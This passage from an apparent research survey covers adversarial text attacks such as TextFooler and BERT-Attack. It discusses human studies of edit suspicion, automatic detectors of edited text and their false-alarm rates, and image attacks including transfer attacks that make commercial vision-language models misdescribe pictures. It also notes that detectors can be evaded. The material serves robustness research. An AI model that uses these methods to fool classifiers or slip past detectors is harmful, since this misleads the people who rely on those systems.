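The suspicion rate probably overstates how odd these attacks usually look, because readers were more suspicious of heavier edits and the researchers deliberately included edits of up to 40% of the words. More than three-quarters of the TextFooler texts that people judged on their own had over a fifth of their words changed, while TextFooler changed 16.7% on average in its original test on short reviews. FGA and IGA also look better in this comparison because they may change at most 20% of the words. Edit size is less of a concern for the labels, because readers' accuracy did not depend on it.

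Readers could often point to the changes. When they knew how many words the attack had altered, they found 52% of the altered words. They would have found a little under a quarter by picking words at random.

Readers were more suspicious of edited texts whose meaning they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The same person gave both ratings within moments, so a reader irritated by a text may have marked it down on both.

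Dyrmishi and colleagues report a different pattern for grammar, but they probably have it backwards. In their account, readers suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none, so errors did not make a text look computer-altered. However, the printed questionnaire asks "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that there are no errors, and the 44.6% is for texts whose readers answered "yes".

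Reversing the answers also resolves two other oddities. In the published results, BERT-Attack's texts contained the fewest errors of any attack, yet readers who compared them with the originals thought that BERT-Attack had added the most. Readers also seemed to see fewer errors in heavily edited texts, while LanguageTool found more. If the answers are the wrong way round, bad grammar also made readers more suspicious, as one would expect.

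### Grading suspicion and predicting it

Asking readers for a score shows how sure they are, which a yes-or-no question does not. Tonni and colleagues asked crowdworkers to score texts from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The texts were short film reviews and versions of them altered by four attacks. The originals averaged 2.05, GeneticAttack's texts 2.23, TextFooler's 2.24, a misspelling attack's 2.55, and BAE's 2.68. The differences between the originals and the first two attacks fell just short of statistical significance.

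These readers were much less suspicious than the ones in the larger survey. They gave a 4 or a 5 to 27% of the edited texts and 17% of the originals, a gap of 10 points, compared with 39 points in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Tonni and colleagues try to reconcile the two results by counting every score above 1 as suspicion. This raises the figures to 71% for edited texts and 61% for originals, so the gap is still 10 points.

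The heavier edits in the larger survey may explain part of the difference. Its participants also had to consider sentiment, grammar and clarity before judging who wrote the text, which probably made them read more closely. Even the ranking of the attacks changed, with BAE the second least suspicious of nine in one study and the most suspicious of four in the other. A suspicion rate therefore means little unless the same readers also judged the original texts.

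People also disagree about individual texts. Three crowdworkers rated each of 315 texts and all gave the same score to only 43. Tonni and colleagues measure disagreement on a text by the average distance of its three scores $k_1, k_2, k_3$ from their median $\tilde{k}$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |k_c - \tilde{k}|$$

Disagreement is 0 if all three raters agree and 1.33 at worst, and it averaged 0.61. They take this as a sign of some shared intuition, but there isn't much of it, since three scores drawn at random from all the ratings in the study would give about 0.70. Showing people the original doesn't seem to help. In their workshop paper on odd edits, Tonni and colleagues had raters judge how close the original and edited versions of film reviews were, and the disagreement was again 0.61.

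Tonni and colleagues then trained a model to predict the suspicion scores. It averages the predictions of BERT, which takes the text as input, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees), which uses 322 numbers, including the share of words changed, counts of grammatical errors and a suspicion score from GPT-4. On the 315 texts with three ratings, the predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the median human score, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The ratings were inconsistent, which limits how well any model can predict them. Standard measures of overlap and similarity with the original text had much weaker correlations, between −0.14 and 0.14.

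The model's score can also serve as a constraint on the attack. Tonni and colleagues made TextFooler reject any edit with a predicted score above 2.5. They tested this on 23 reviews for which the ordinary attack had produced especially suspicious texts. Five people compared the two versions of each review and chose the one that looked human-written. The majority chose the constrained version for 18 of the 23 reviews.

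On the five-point scale, the average fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the level of TextFooler's typical output. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small and the standard to beat was low. One of the preferred versions reads "oliveira seems to undertaken silent image representation with every mournful composition." The paper also doesn't report whether readers still gave the constrained texts the original label, so the constraint may have replaced odd words with smoother ones that change the correct label.

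### Filtering a benchmark by hand

Readers can also remove bad texts before anyone tests a model on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark this way from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Crowdworkers first practised on 20 ordinary examples and could continue only if they got at least 85% right. Five of them then labelled each edited text. A text stayed in the benchmark if at least four of the five chose its original label.

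According to the abstract, around 90% of the generated texts changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Software removed most of these texts before any person saw them. It filtered out texts that fooled only one of three models, and texts in which an attack had changed more than 15% of the words. For word-level attacks on film reviews, the software removed 78% of the texts and people rejected another 12%, which is 53% of the texts they saw. On MultiNLI, people rejected 71% of the texts they saw.

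Even these lower figures depend on the procedure. An edit that really changes a text's meaning should "fool" every competent model, so keeping only the texts that fooled all three probably raised the share of invalid ones. The four-out-of-five rule is also strict. Individual qualified workers correctly labelled 89.2% of unedited film reviews and 80.4% of unedited MultiNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of the unedited reviews and 25% of the unedited pairs would fail the rule too.

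Rejection rates depended heavily on the type of edit. On film reviews, people rejected 63% of the TextFooler texts they saw but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which misspells words. A text can also pass the filter without being plausible. One example in the benchmark is "What people who you've never met have infected your life the most?", where the original had "influenced". People can still understand the question, so the text is valid, but it doesn't read like normal writing.

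### Designing a reader study

A sound study mixes unedited originals in with the edited texts and shows each reader only one version of any text. Without the originals, the tester will blame the edits for mistakes and suspicions that the original writing would have caused anyway. In the reader test by Morris and colleagues, five of ten readers suspected an unedited review that begins "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue".

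The label question should come before any mention of tampering, because someone hunting for altered words reads differently from someone deciding whether a reviewer liked a film. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for the label first on every text, but they had already explained computer alteration at the start of the questionnaire. It would be better to have one group of readers label the texts and another judge whether they look altered. The label question also needs a "can't tell" option. With only two choices, a reader who can't make sense of a text will pick the right label half the time, which is why the survey's results are consistent with a share of damaged texts anywhere from 22% to 44%.

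Readers who rate how suspicious a text seems all need the same information about how common the edits are. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group of raters that most of the texts had been altered by a computer, the average suspicion score rose from 2.35 to 2.60, though the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The question about meaning should come last, with both versions shown side by side. It should ask whether the edit preserves the meaning, because asking whether the texts are "similar" tends to inflate the ratings. The answer can't replace the label, since a text can get the right label even when readers think its meaning has changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers rated TextFooler's preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, although 86% of its texts got the right label.

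How many people are needed depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate an average, it is better to spread the work over many texts with one reader each than to have several people read a few. If a share $p$ of $n$ texts keeps its label, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a share of 72%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 texts and 4 with 400. The real uncertainty is larger when only a few people read all the texts, because each reader's habits affect many of the judgments. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the original TextFooler study used just two readers.

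The tester needs several people to read a particular text to decide whether it is valid. Among the workers who qualified for *Adversarial GLUE*, individuals were right on 89.2% of ordinary film reviews and a vote was right on 95.0%. Extra votes help only to a limited extent, because some reviews are ambiguous to everyone.

The tester should measure agreement on the originals as well as on the edited texts. Wang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It was 0.74 for unedited film reviews and averaged 0.26 for the edited ones before filtering. The high agreement on unedited reviews shows that the workers could do the task, so most of the disagreement came from the edits. Kappa rose to 0.52 after filtering, but it was bound to rise because the filter removed the texts on which people disagreed.

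### Longer texts and newer attacks

The studies of suspicion used short English reviews, one task (sentiment), and attacks published between 2018 and 2021. Longer texts may hide edits much better. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people tried to tell which research papers an attack had edited. They were right 50% of the time for BERT-Attack, no better than guessing, and 63% of the time for TextFooler. Even when they knew that a paper contained an edit, they found the right paragraph in only 8% of cases for BERT-Attack and 26% for TextFooler. *Breaking the Reviewer* attributes the low detection rates for BERT-Attack to its natural synonyms, but the length of the papers is a more likely explanation, because readers of short reviews suspected 64% of BERT-Attack's texts.

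Newer attacks use large language models to write the edits. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), for example, several models are used together to mislead a classifier that is itself a large language model. Research on how readers see such texts has not kept pace, and Tonni and colleagues listed the question as future work in November 2025. In *LBA* (2026), people labeled the edited texts, but GPT-4o judged their fluency, and the texts in that evaluation were aimed at BERT.

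The few existing results suggest that suspicion will be less of an obstacle for these attacks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a language model to generate the whole edited text. Four people judged its output on a task about whether company emails contain sensitive information. They labeled 84% of the originals and 82% of the edited texts correctly, and rated the edited texts slightly more natural (4.11 out of 5, versus 3.93). Qwen's two-word replacements in the translation study by Kalikman and colleagues also came close to the originals for grammar and plausibility.

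Validity is less certain, since many of the mathematics problems that GPT-4o edited for CatAttack lost their original meaning.

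## Detecting edited text automatically

A system in daily use can't show every message to a panel of readers, and it usually has no original to compare the message with, so an automatic detector has to work from the message alone. It computes a score that tends to be higher for edited texts and flags anything above a threshold. A moderation system might then pass the flagged text to a person. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that a company using a classifier to learn what its customers think can discard the flagged text instead.

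A detector's detection rate is the share of edited texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary texts it flags. Researchers often test these detectors by fixing the false-alarm rate at 10% and reporting the detection rate.

### Rare words

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this on IMDB in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. The typical word that GeneticAttack replaced occurred about 665 times in the training reviews, while the typical new word occurred about 55 times, even excluding new words that never occurred there. Synonyms picked at random showed an even larger gap, so the rarity comes from using synonyms, not from searching for ones that fool the model. Someone who writes with a thesaurus would show the same shift toward rarer words.

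For this reason, their detector also checks whether the rare words affect the answer. It replaces each rare word in the text $X$ with its most common synonym, which gives a new version $X'$, and sends both versions to the target model. If $y$ is the label the model gave to $X$ and $F_y$ is its confidence in that label, the detector flags the text when

$$F_y(X) - F_y(X') > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ sets the false-alarm rate. In one example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which a RoBERTa classifier labelled negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector put "smart" and "sweet" back, and the confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%.

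Names cause false alarms because they are rare and have no real synonyms. An unedited review mentioned "a tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". The detector changed the skateboarder's name to "kevin pitch" and the music to "new sea music", and the classifier's label flipped.

With a false alarm rate of about 10%, the method caught 76% of the texts edited by PWWS and 82% of those edited by GeneticAttack on IMDB. On the much shorter texts of SST, it caught 66% and 57%, respectively.

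### Thin regions of feature space

Just before it chooses a label, a classifier such as BERT represents the text as a vector of 768 numbers, its features. Training texts with the same label tend to cluster together, and edited texts often land where there are few training texts. Yoo and colleagues fit a normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each label's cluster. If $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cluster for label $k$ and $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely it spreads in each direction, the density at a feature vector $z$ is

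$$p(z \mid k) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)\right)$$

The detector flags texts with low density. The term $\Sigma_k^{-1}$ makes a given distance count for more in directions where ordinary texts hardly vary.

Fitting the curve directly works poorly because the features have too many dimensions and a few stray training texts distort the fit. Yoo and colleagues therefore compress the features to 100 dimensions and fit the curve to the most tightly grouped texts. On IMDB, this raised the detection rate from 76% to 88% for PWWS and from 86% to 97% for TextFooler.

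The method needs white-box access but no examples of edited text. It also works poorly on short texts. On SST, where the median text has 16 words, it caught 66% of the texts that TextFooler edited to fool BERT, 54% of those edited by PWWS and 48% of those edited by BAE.

### Masking suspicious words

If a wrong answer depends on a few substituted words, hiding those words should change the answer. *RTD-Guard*, a detector by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), looks for them with ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot which words in a sentence another model has replaced. The detector hides the five tokens ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements and queries the target model again. It flags the text if the target model's confidence in its original answer shifts by more than about 0.3.

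In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. Hiding the suspicious words restored the science and technology label with a confidence of 0.96, so the confidence in world news must have dropped to 0.04 or less.

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) look at the model's internal vector for the text instead of its answer. They hide one word at a time and measure how far the vector moves. The average cosine distance was 0.028 for edited texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones. They attribute the difference to the altered words, but hiding random words gave almost the same ratio between edited and ordinary texts, so edited texts seem less stable throughout.

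A small network then learns from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of text apart. Averaged over three datasets and two target models, its accuracy was 93% for a misspelling attack, 89% for TextFooler and 83% for BERT-Attack. The network can fail on attacks that were not in its training data. When trained only on misspellings, it had an F1 score of 0.943 on misspellings but 0.649 on BERT-Attack. That is lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging every text, if half of the test texts were edited.

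### Perplexity in windows

A detector can also flag texts whose perplexity is too high, but one odd word has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. Making one token 100 times less likely raises the perplexity of a 100-token text by less than 5%, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between texts.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore splits the text into windows of ten tokens and uses the highest perplexity of any window. The same odd token now multiplies its window's perplexity by $100^{1/10}$, or about 1.6, however long the text is. *SCI-Defense* (2026) still uses this method.

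Windows also give ordinary texts more chances to trigger the alarm. If each ordinary window has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of ten windows has a 9.6% chance of triggering a false alarm, and a text of a hundred windows has a 63% chance. In *Baseline Defenses*, the perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics are especially likely to cause false alarms. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that perplexity varied so much from text to text that any threshold would produce many errors.

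Fluent adversarial text may not have high perplexity. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity could detect adversarial documents aimed at question-answering systems that look up sources. It reported the AUC, which is the chance that a random adversarial text has higher perplexity than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two sets of general questions and 0.197 on financial ones. The adversarial financial documents usually had lower perplexity than the real ones, so a filter for high perplexity would mostly have flagged the wrong texts.

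### How the detectors compare

Zhu and colleagues compared detectors on the same edited texts. These are the percentages caught on IMDB, with a BERT classifier as the target and false alarms at 10%:

| Signal | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 43.9 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Rare words | 84.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 72.6 |
| Density | 96.6 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| Deleting each word in turn | 97.6 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
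| Masking (RTD-Guard) | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.3 |

Flagging texts at random would catch 10%, so perplexity adds little against BAE. The rare-word method also does worse against BAE, because a masked language model tends to suggest common words. Deleting each word in turn works nearly as well as RTD-Guard but needs one query per word. On 2,444 news items, it took 384 seconds and RTD-Guard took 35.

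The high detection rates partly reflect how poor the edits are. Most of PWWS's replacements have the wrong sense, and even TFAdjusted, with its strict limits, produced phrases such as "world oil marketed". A model trained to spot replaced words should find these easily. The comparison doesn't show how well it would detect a well-chosen synonym.

Detection accuracy also varies with the length of the text. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) retested some of the detectors on equal numbers of ordinary texts and texts edited by PWWS. The word-deletion method was right 92% to 94% of the time on news items but only 56% to 77% of the time on short film reviews, depending on the classifier. The rare-word method varied less, with 89% to 92% right on news items and 82% to 84% on reviews.

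### What a false-alarm rate means in practice

To set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, a tester scores a large sample of ordinary texts, picks the value that only 1% of them exceed, and then checks it on fresh texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, did this for nine detectors of machine-written text. They set the thresholds on half of the human-written documents. On the other half, the detectors flagged 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in another.

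The sample has to be large. With 1,000 texts, only ten would lie above a threshold set to flag 1%, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. The sample also has to resemble the texts that the system will receive. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, RADAR, one of the nine detectors, flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

Even an exact 1% is a lot for a busy service. A million ordinary messages a day would produce 10,000 false alarms. Let $r$ be the share of messages that are edited, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged messages that really are edited is

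$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,a}$$

If 1,000 of the million messages are edited and the detector catches 90% of them, it flags 900 edited messages and 9,990 ordinary ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. Checking one day's alarms at half a minute each would take a person about 91 hours. At the 10% false-alarm rate of the published tests, about 1% of the alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught 98% of the edited messages.

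So many false alarms may lead moderators to stop trusting the detector. Rusert showed that an attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose, while the classifier still gives the right answer.

### Character, word and sentence edits

Much of the evidence on how different kinds of edit affect detection comes from a neighbouring task, recognising machine-written text after someone has edited it. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained one detector on edited texts. They also built a second version, which receives measurements of how much a text changes when software puts it into a standard form. These are the percentages of machine-written texts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate:

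| Edits | Trained on edited texts | With the added measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed character edits | 59.3 | 91.2 |
| Mixed word edits | 53.3 | 88.7 |
| Mixed sentence edits | 48.8 | 82.6 |
| Paraphrase alone | 51.2 | 85.4 |
| Look-alike characters alone | 43.5 | 92.1 |

Sentence edits were the hardest group for both versions. Paraphrase was the hardest single edit for the second version, but look-alike characters were harder than paraphrase for the first. All of these figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 109 human texts, so a 1% false-alarm rate is about one text.

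Shill and Nandi used far more human texts and got a different ranking of the edits. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, caught 74% of unedited machine texts, 68% after paraphrasing and 30% after synonym swaps. Swaps lowered the detection rate more than paraphrasing did for seven of the nine detectors. But the paraphrases came from a single pass of one 2023 program, so paraphrased text in general may be harder to detect than these results suggest.

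Character edits are the easiest to repair. Simple cleaning software exactly restored 97% of documents after an attack inserted invisible characters. It could not undo synonym swaps or paraphrases.

A good paraphrase may contain no odd word for a detector to find. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) trains a model to reverse paraphrasing and treats the number of changes it makes as a sign that someone has paraphrased the text. Used with such a check, the model raised the AUC of seven machine-text detectors by an average of 22%. Shill and Nandi tested a different defence, scoring five paraphrases of each text instead of the text itself. This lowered one detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when an attack had already paraphrased the machine-written texts.

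Even a reliable paraphrase detector would not reveal why someone had paraphrased a text. Many honest writers use software to reword their sentences.

### What a fair test requires

A detector tested only on attacks that were not designed to evade it will look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images, and all ten failed against attacks designed to evade them. For text, Yoo and colleagues tested their density method against attackers who knew how it worked but could not see the model's parameters, and the AUC fell by about three to six points. Attackers with full access could get past the detector, though their texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the originals. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on attacks made without knowledge of it, so its rates of 96% and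 above are a best case.

A fair test of a detector needs attackers who know about it and try to mislead both it and the target model at once. The tester should set the detection threshold beforehand and report results separately for each kind of edit and text length.

The test should also include human texts with innocent edits. Shill and Nandi point out that people routinely correct the grammar or change the formatting of their writing, and that invisible characters can get into human text too. When they inserted such characters only into machine-written texts, the AUC of one simple detector rose from 0.75 to almost 1, which looks like an improvement. When they did the same to the human texts, the AUC was 0.58, and the detector flagged 98% of the human texts. In their second collection, it flagged all of them.

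Tests of a detector should also include failed attacks. Most studies keep only the edits that fooled the target model, as Yoo and colleagues did in their main experiments, but a real system would also receive edits that failed to fool it.

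## Comparing the cost and visibility of text and image attacks

An attacker who can see inside a model can usually fool it with less effort using an image than using text. A computer can change every pixel of an image by an amount nobody notices, but there is no equivalent change for text.

### Nudging every pixel at once

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image attacks usually limit how much each value can change. Researchers often write this limit, called epsilon ($\epsilon$), as a fraction of 255 because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With an epsilon of 8/255, a stored value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

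In a white-box attack, the gradient shows how the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) would respond to a small change in each value. One backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 numbers. The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 then moves every value by the full epsilon, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

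Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attack can change every value by the maximum allowed.

The gradient is only accurate close to the original image. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

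$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The "clip" operation is the projection. It pulls back any value that has moved more than epsilon from where it started.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran both attacks on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.63% on the original images. With an epsilon of 0.15, one step lowered it to 60.20% and twenty steps to 32.47%.

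A simple linear model shows why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and that the weights average 0.001 in size. Moving one value by 8/255 changes the score by about 0.00003. Moving all of them, each in the direction that lowers the score, changes it by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

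If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, this lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 7%. With random noise of the same size, most of the pushes would cancel out, so the score would typically move by only 0.012 if the weights were all equal in size. This is why a network can withstand heavy random noise, as Szegedy and colleagues found, and still fail on a much smaller change chosen by a search.

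Real networks, which are not linear, can be just as fragile. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained a standard image network to recognise 200 species of bird. An attack with an epsilon of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, cut its accuracy from 73.72% to 0.15%. At the same epsilon, the accuracy of a related network that sorted much smaller images, with 3,072 values each, into 100 classes fell from 70.90% to 14.42%. The drop may be smaller partly because the attack had fewer values to change, though the images and networks also differed.

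Epsilon varies widely between studies. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2/255, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 16/255. Hummel and colleagues go up to 0.30, or about 77/255, on handwritten digits. A change that large would be glaring in a photograph, but the digits remain readable because they are mostly plain black and white. A success rate for an image attack therefore means little unless its epsilon is also reported.

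### Why a word has no small step

A language model also turns its input into numbers, and a white-box attacker can calculate a gradient for them. But a vector slightly different from the one for "delightful" doesn't belong to any word, so the attacker has to switch to the vector of another word, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a large change poorly. It can still help the attacker shortlist words, as in Wallace and colleagues' search for universal triggers, but the attacker has to run the model on each candidate to measure its actual effect.

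A text also has far fewer parts to change than an image. Three swaps in a twenty-word review would each have to contribute about 1.6 to move the score in the linear example by 4.7, which is 50,000 times as much as each pixel value contributed. A word that has that much effect on the score often matters to the reader too. This is probably one reason so many word swaps change the correct answer, while tiny pixel changes almost never do.

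### Queries to the target model

Because a text attack has to test its candidates one by one, its cost grows with the length of the text. Jin and colleagues counted the queries that TextFooler sent to BERT:

| Texts | Average length in words | Queries per text | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 166 | 8.3 |
| AG News | 43 | 357 | 8.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 827 | 5.4 |
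| IMDB reviews | 215 | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 4,403 | 5.0 |

TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words by importance, and the rest to try synonyms. The number of queries depends on the target model as well as the length of the text. On the IMDB reviews, TextFooler needed 524 queries to attack an older convolutional network and 1,134 to attack BERT, against which it failed more often.

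The search method can increase the number of queries much further. Morris and colleagues found a query ratio of over forty to one for GeneticAttack's search. At that ratio, a review that takes TextFooler 166 queries would take over 6,600.

A white-box image attack doesn't need this kind of trial and error, but each gradient step takes more computing than a query. A query is one forward pass through the network. A gradient step also needs a backward pass, which Zhao and colleagues put at roughly twice the computing of a forward pass. One step is therefore equivalent to about three queries, and a twenty-step attack to about sixty. This is still well below TextFooler's 166 queries for a short review, and it doesn't increase with the length of a text as TextFooler's total does.

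The advantage shrinks when the attacker sees only the model's scores. In the linear example, an attacker could change one value at a time and keep each change that lowers the score. Reducing the model's confidence from 90% to 50% this way would take about 70,000 queries. Practical attacks need far fewer, because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the score in the same direction and the attacker can change a whole patch at once. Square Attack, one of four attacks in the standard test suite that Redgrave and Czajka used, recolours randomly chosen squares and keeps the changes that help. A text attacker has an easier starting point, because a short review has only twenty words to test.

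If the model returns only a label, the attacker sees no effect from most trial changes. The attacker can instead start with a picture that the model already labels wrongly and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. If each query halves the remaining interval, eight queries locate the point where the label changes to within 1/256 of the distance between the two pictures. That point is usually still far from the original, so the attacker needs many more queries to explore the boundary between the two labels. Label-only attacks on text follow a similar plan, starting from a heavily edited version of the original.

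### Attacks built on other models

An image attacker can also avoid querying the target during the search. They build the perturbation on models that they can download and hope that it works on the target too. To improve the odds, they can attack several models at once. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, maximise the average loss of $M$ models with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$:

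$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} L(x + \delta, y, \theta_m)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and the condition below "max" means that no value may change by more than epsilon. A perturbation that misleads all of these models is more likely to mislead another one, although it tends to work less well on models with a different design.

Zhao and colleagues used such an attack, M-Attack-V2, to try to make commercial models that accept images describe one picture as if it were another chosen by the attacker. With an epsilon of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 60% of pictures with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models are from 2026, and none of the word-substitution attacks covered earlier succeeded as often against models this recent.

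The main test used only 100 pairs of pictures, so the figures are approximate. In a separate comparison of epsilons, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 68% at 16/255, 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255. On a set of 1,000 pairs, the figure at 16/255 was 53%.

Zhao and colleagues report that a light version of the attack takes about 24 seconds per image on one graphics card. This version averages the gradients from two crops of the picture at each of 300 steps. The main tests used ten crops, which takes about five times as much computation. The extra crops help because even slightly different crops produce gradients with little similarity. The networks cut a picture into fixed patches before processing it, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

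Suppose a query to a small classifier on the attacker's own machine takes a hundredth of a second. TextFooler's queries would take under two seconds for a short review and 44 seconds for a long article, not counting the time the sentence encoder needs to process every candidate. With a commercial model that took two seconds to answer each query, the same attacks would take five and a half minutes for the review and nearly two and a half hours for the article. The image attack would need one query, to deliver the finished picture.

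Image attacks have a further advantage over text attacks when the time spent checking the results is included. A small epsilon keeps the picture so close to the original that its correct label is rarely in doubt, so nobody has to look at every image. With text, people have to read the edited versions to check that the labels still hold. If five people read each edited review, as in the filtering for *Adversarial GLUE*, and each spends half a minute on it, checking 1,000 reviews takes about 42 hours of work. The computing for those reviews, at a hundredth of a second per query, would take less than half an hour.

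### How often people notice

Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". At 8/255, people flagged 27.4% of the perturbed pictures and 6.9% of the clean ones. At 16/255, they flagged 42% and 2%.

The reader studies of text also report both figures, so a rough comparison is possible. A standard measure from psychology, $d'$, allows for the fact that some groups are readier than others to call something altered. If $h$ is the share of altered items that people flag and $f$ the share of unaltered ones, then

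$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A value of 0 means that people can't tell the two apart at all.

| Study | Altered items flagged | Unaltered items flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, images at 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| Zhao and colleagues, images at 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, nine text attacks | 60.3% | 21.4% | 1.05 |
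| Tonni and colleagues, four text attacks | 27% | 17% | 0.34 |

Measured by $d'$, the pictures at 16/255 were the easiest to tell apart from the originals, and those at 8/255 were about as hard as the heavily edited reviews in the larger text survey. Readers in that survey flagged a larger share of the edited text (60.3%) than people did of the pictures at 16/255, but they also flagged a fifth of the ordinary reviews, while people almost never flagged a clean picture.

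Redgrave and Czajka tested 330 people on bird photographs perturbed at epsilons from 1/255 to 8/255. People missed most of the smallest perturbations but detected a majority from 4/255 upwards. At 8/255 they detected over 80%, compared with 27.4% in Zhao and colleagues' study.

The design of the bird study probably explains much of this gap. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed, so they could remember a cleaner version of the same bird. Anyone who noticed that four-fifths of the pictures were perturbed would have had good reason to answer "perturbed" when in doubt. The instructions also showed a picture perturbed at 8/255 beside a clean one, which taught people what to look for. The attacks were different too, and perturbations with the same epsilon can look different.

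A second test by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the visibility of a perturbation depends on the attack. Ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half were perturbed, though all were, and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. People picked 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack and only 32% of those from M-Attack-V2. Because people had to pick half of the pictures, these percentages rank the attacks but aren't detection rates. The average size of the change doesn't explain the ranking either. Another attack, SSA-CWA, changed pixel values slightly more on average than AnyAttack did, but people picked only 54% of its pictures.

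Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a better measure of visibility. They showed people two pictures for one second each, with a quarter of a second of blank screen in between, and asked whether the pictures were the same. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The researchers then compared the answers for seven kinds of attack with a distance called LPIPS, which measures how differently a neural network responds to the two pictures. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of the network's internal values for picture $x$, suitably scaled, the distance is

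$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

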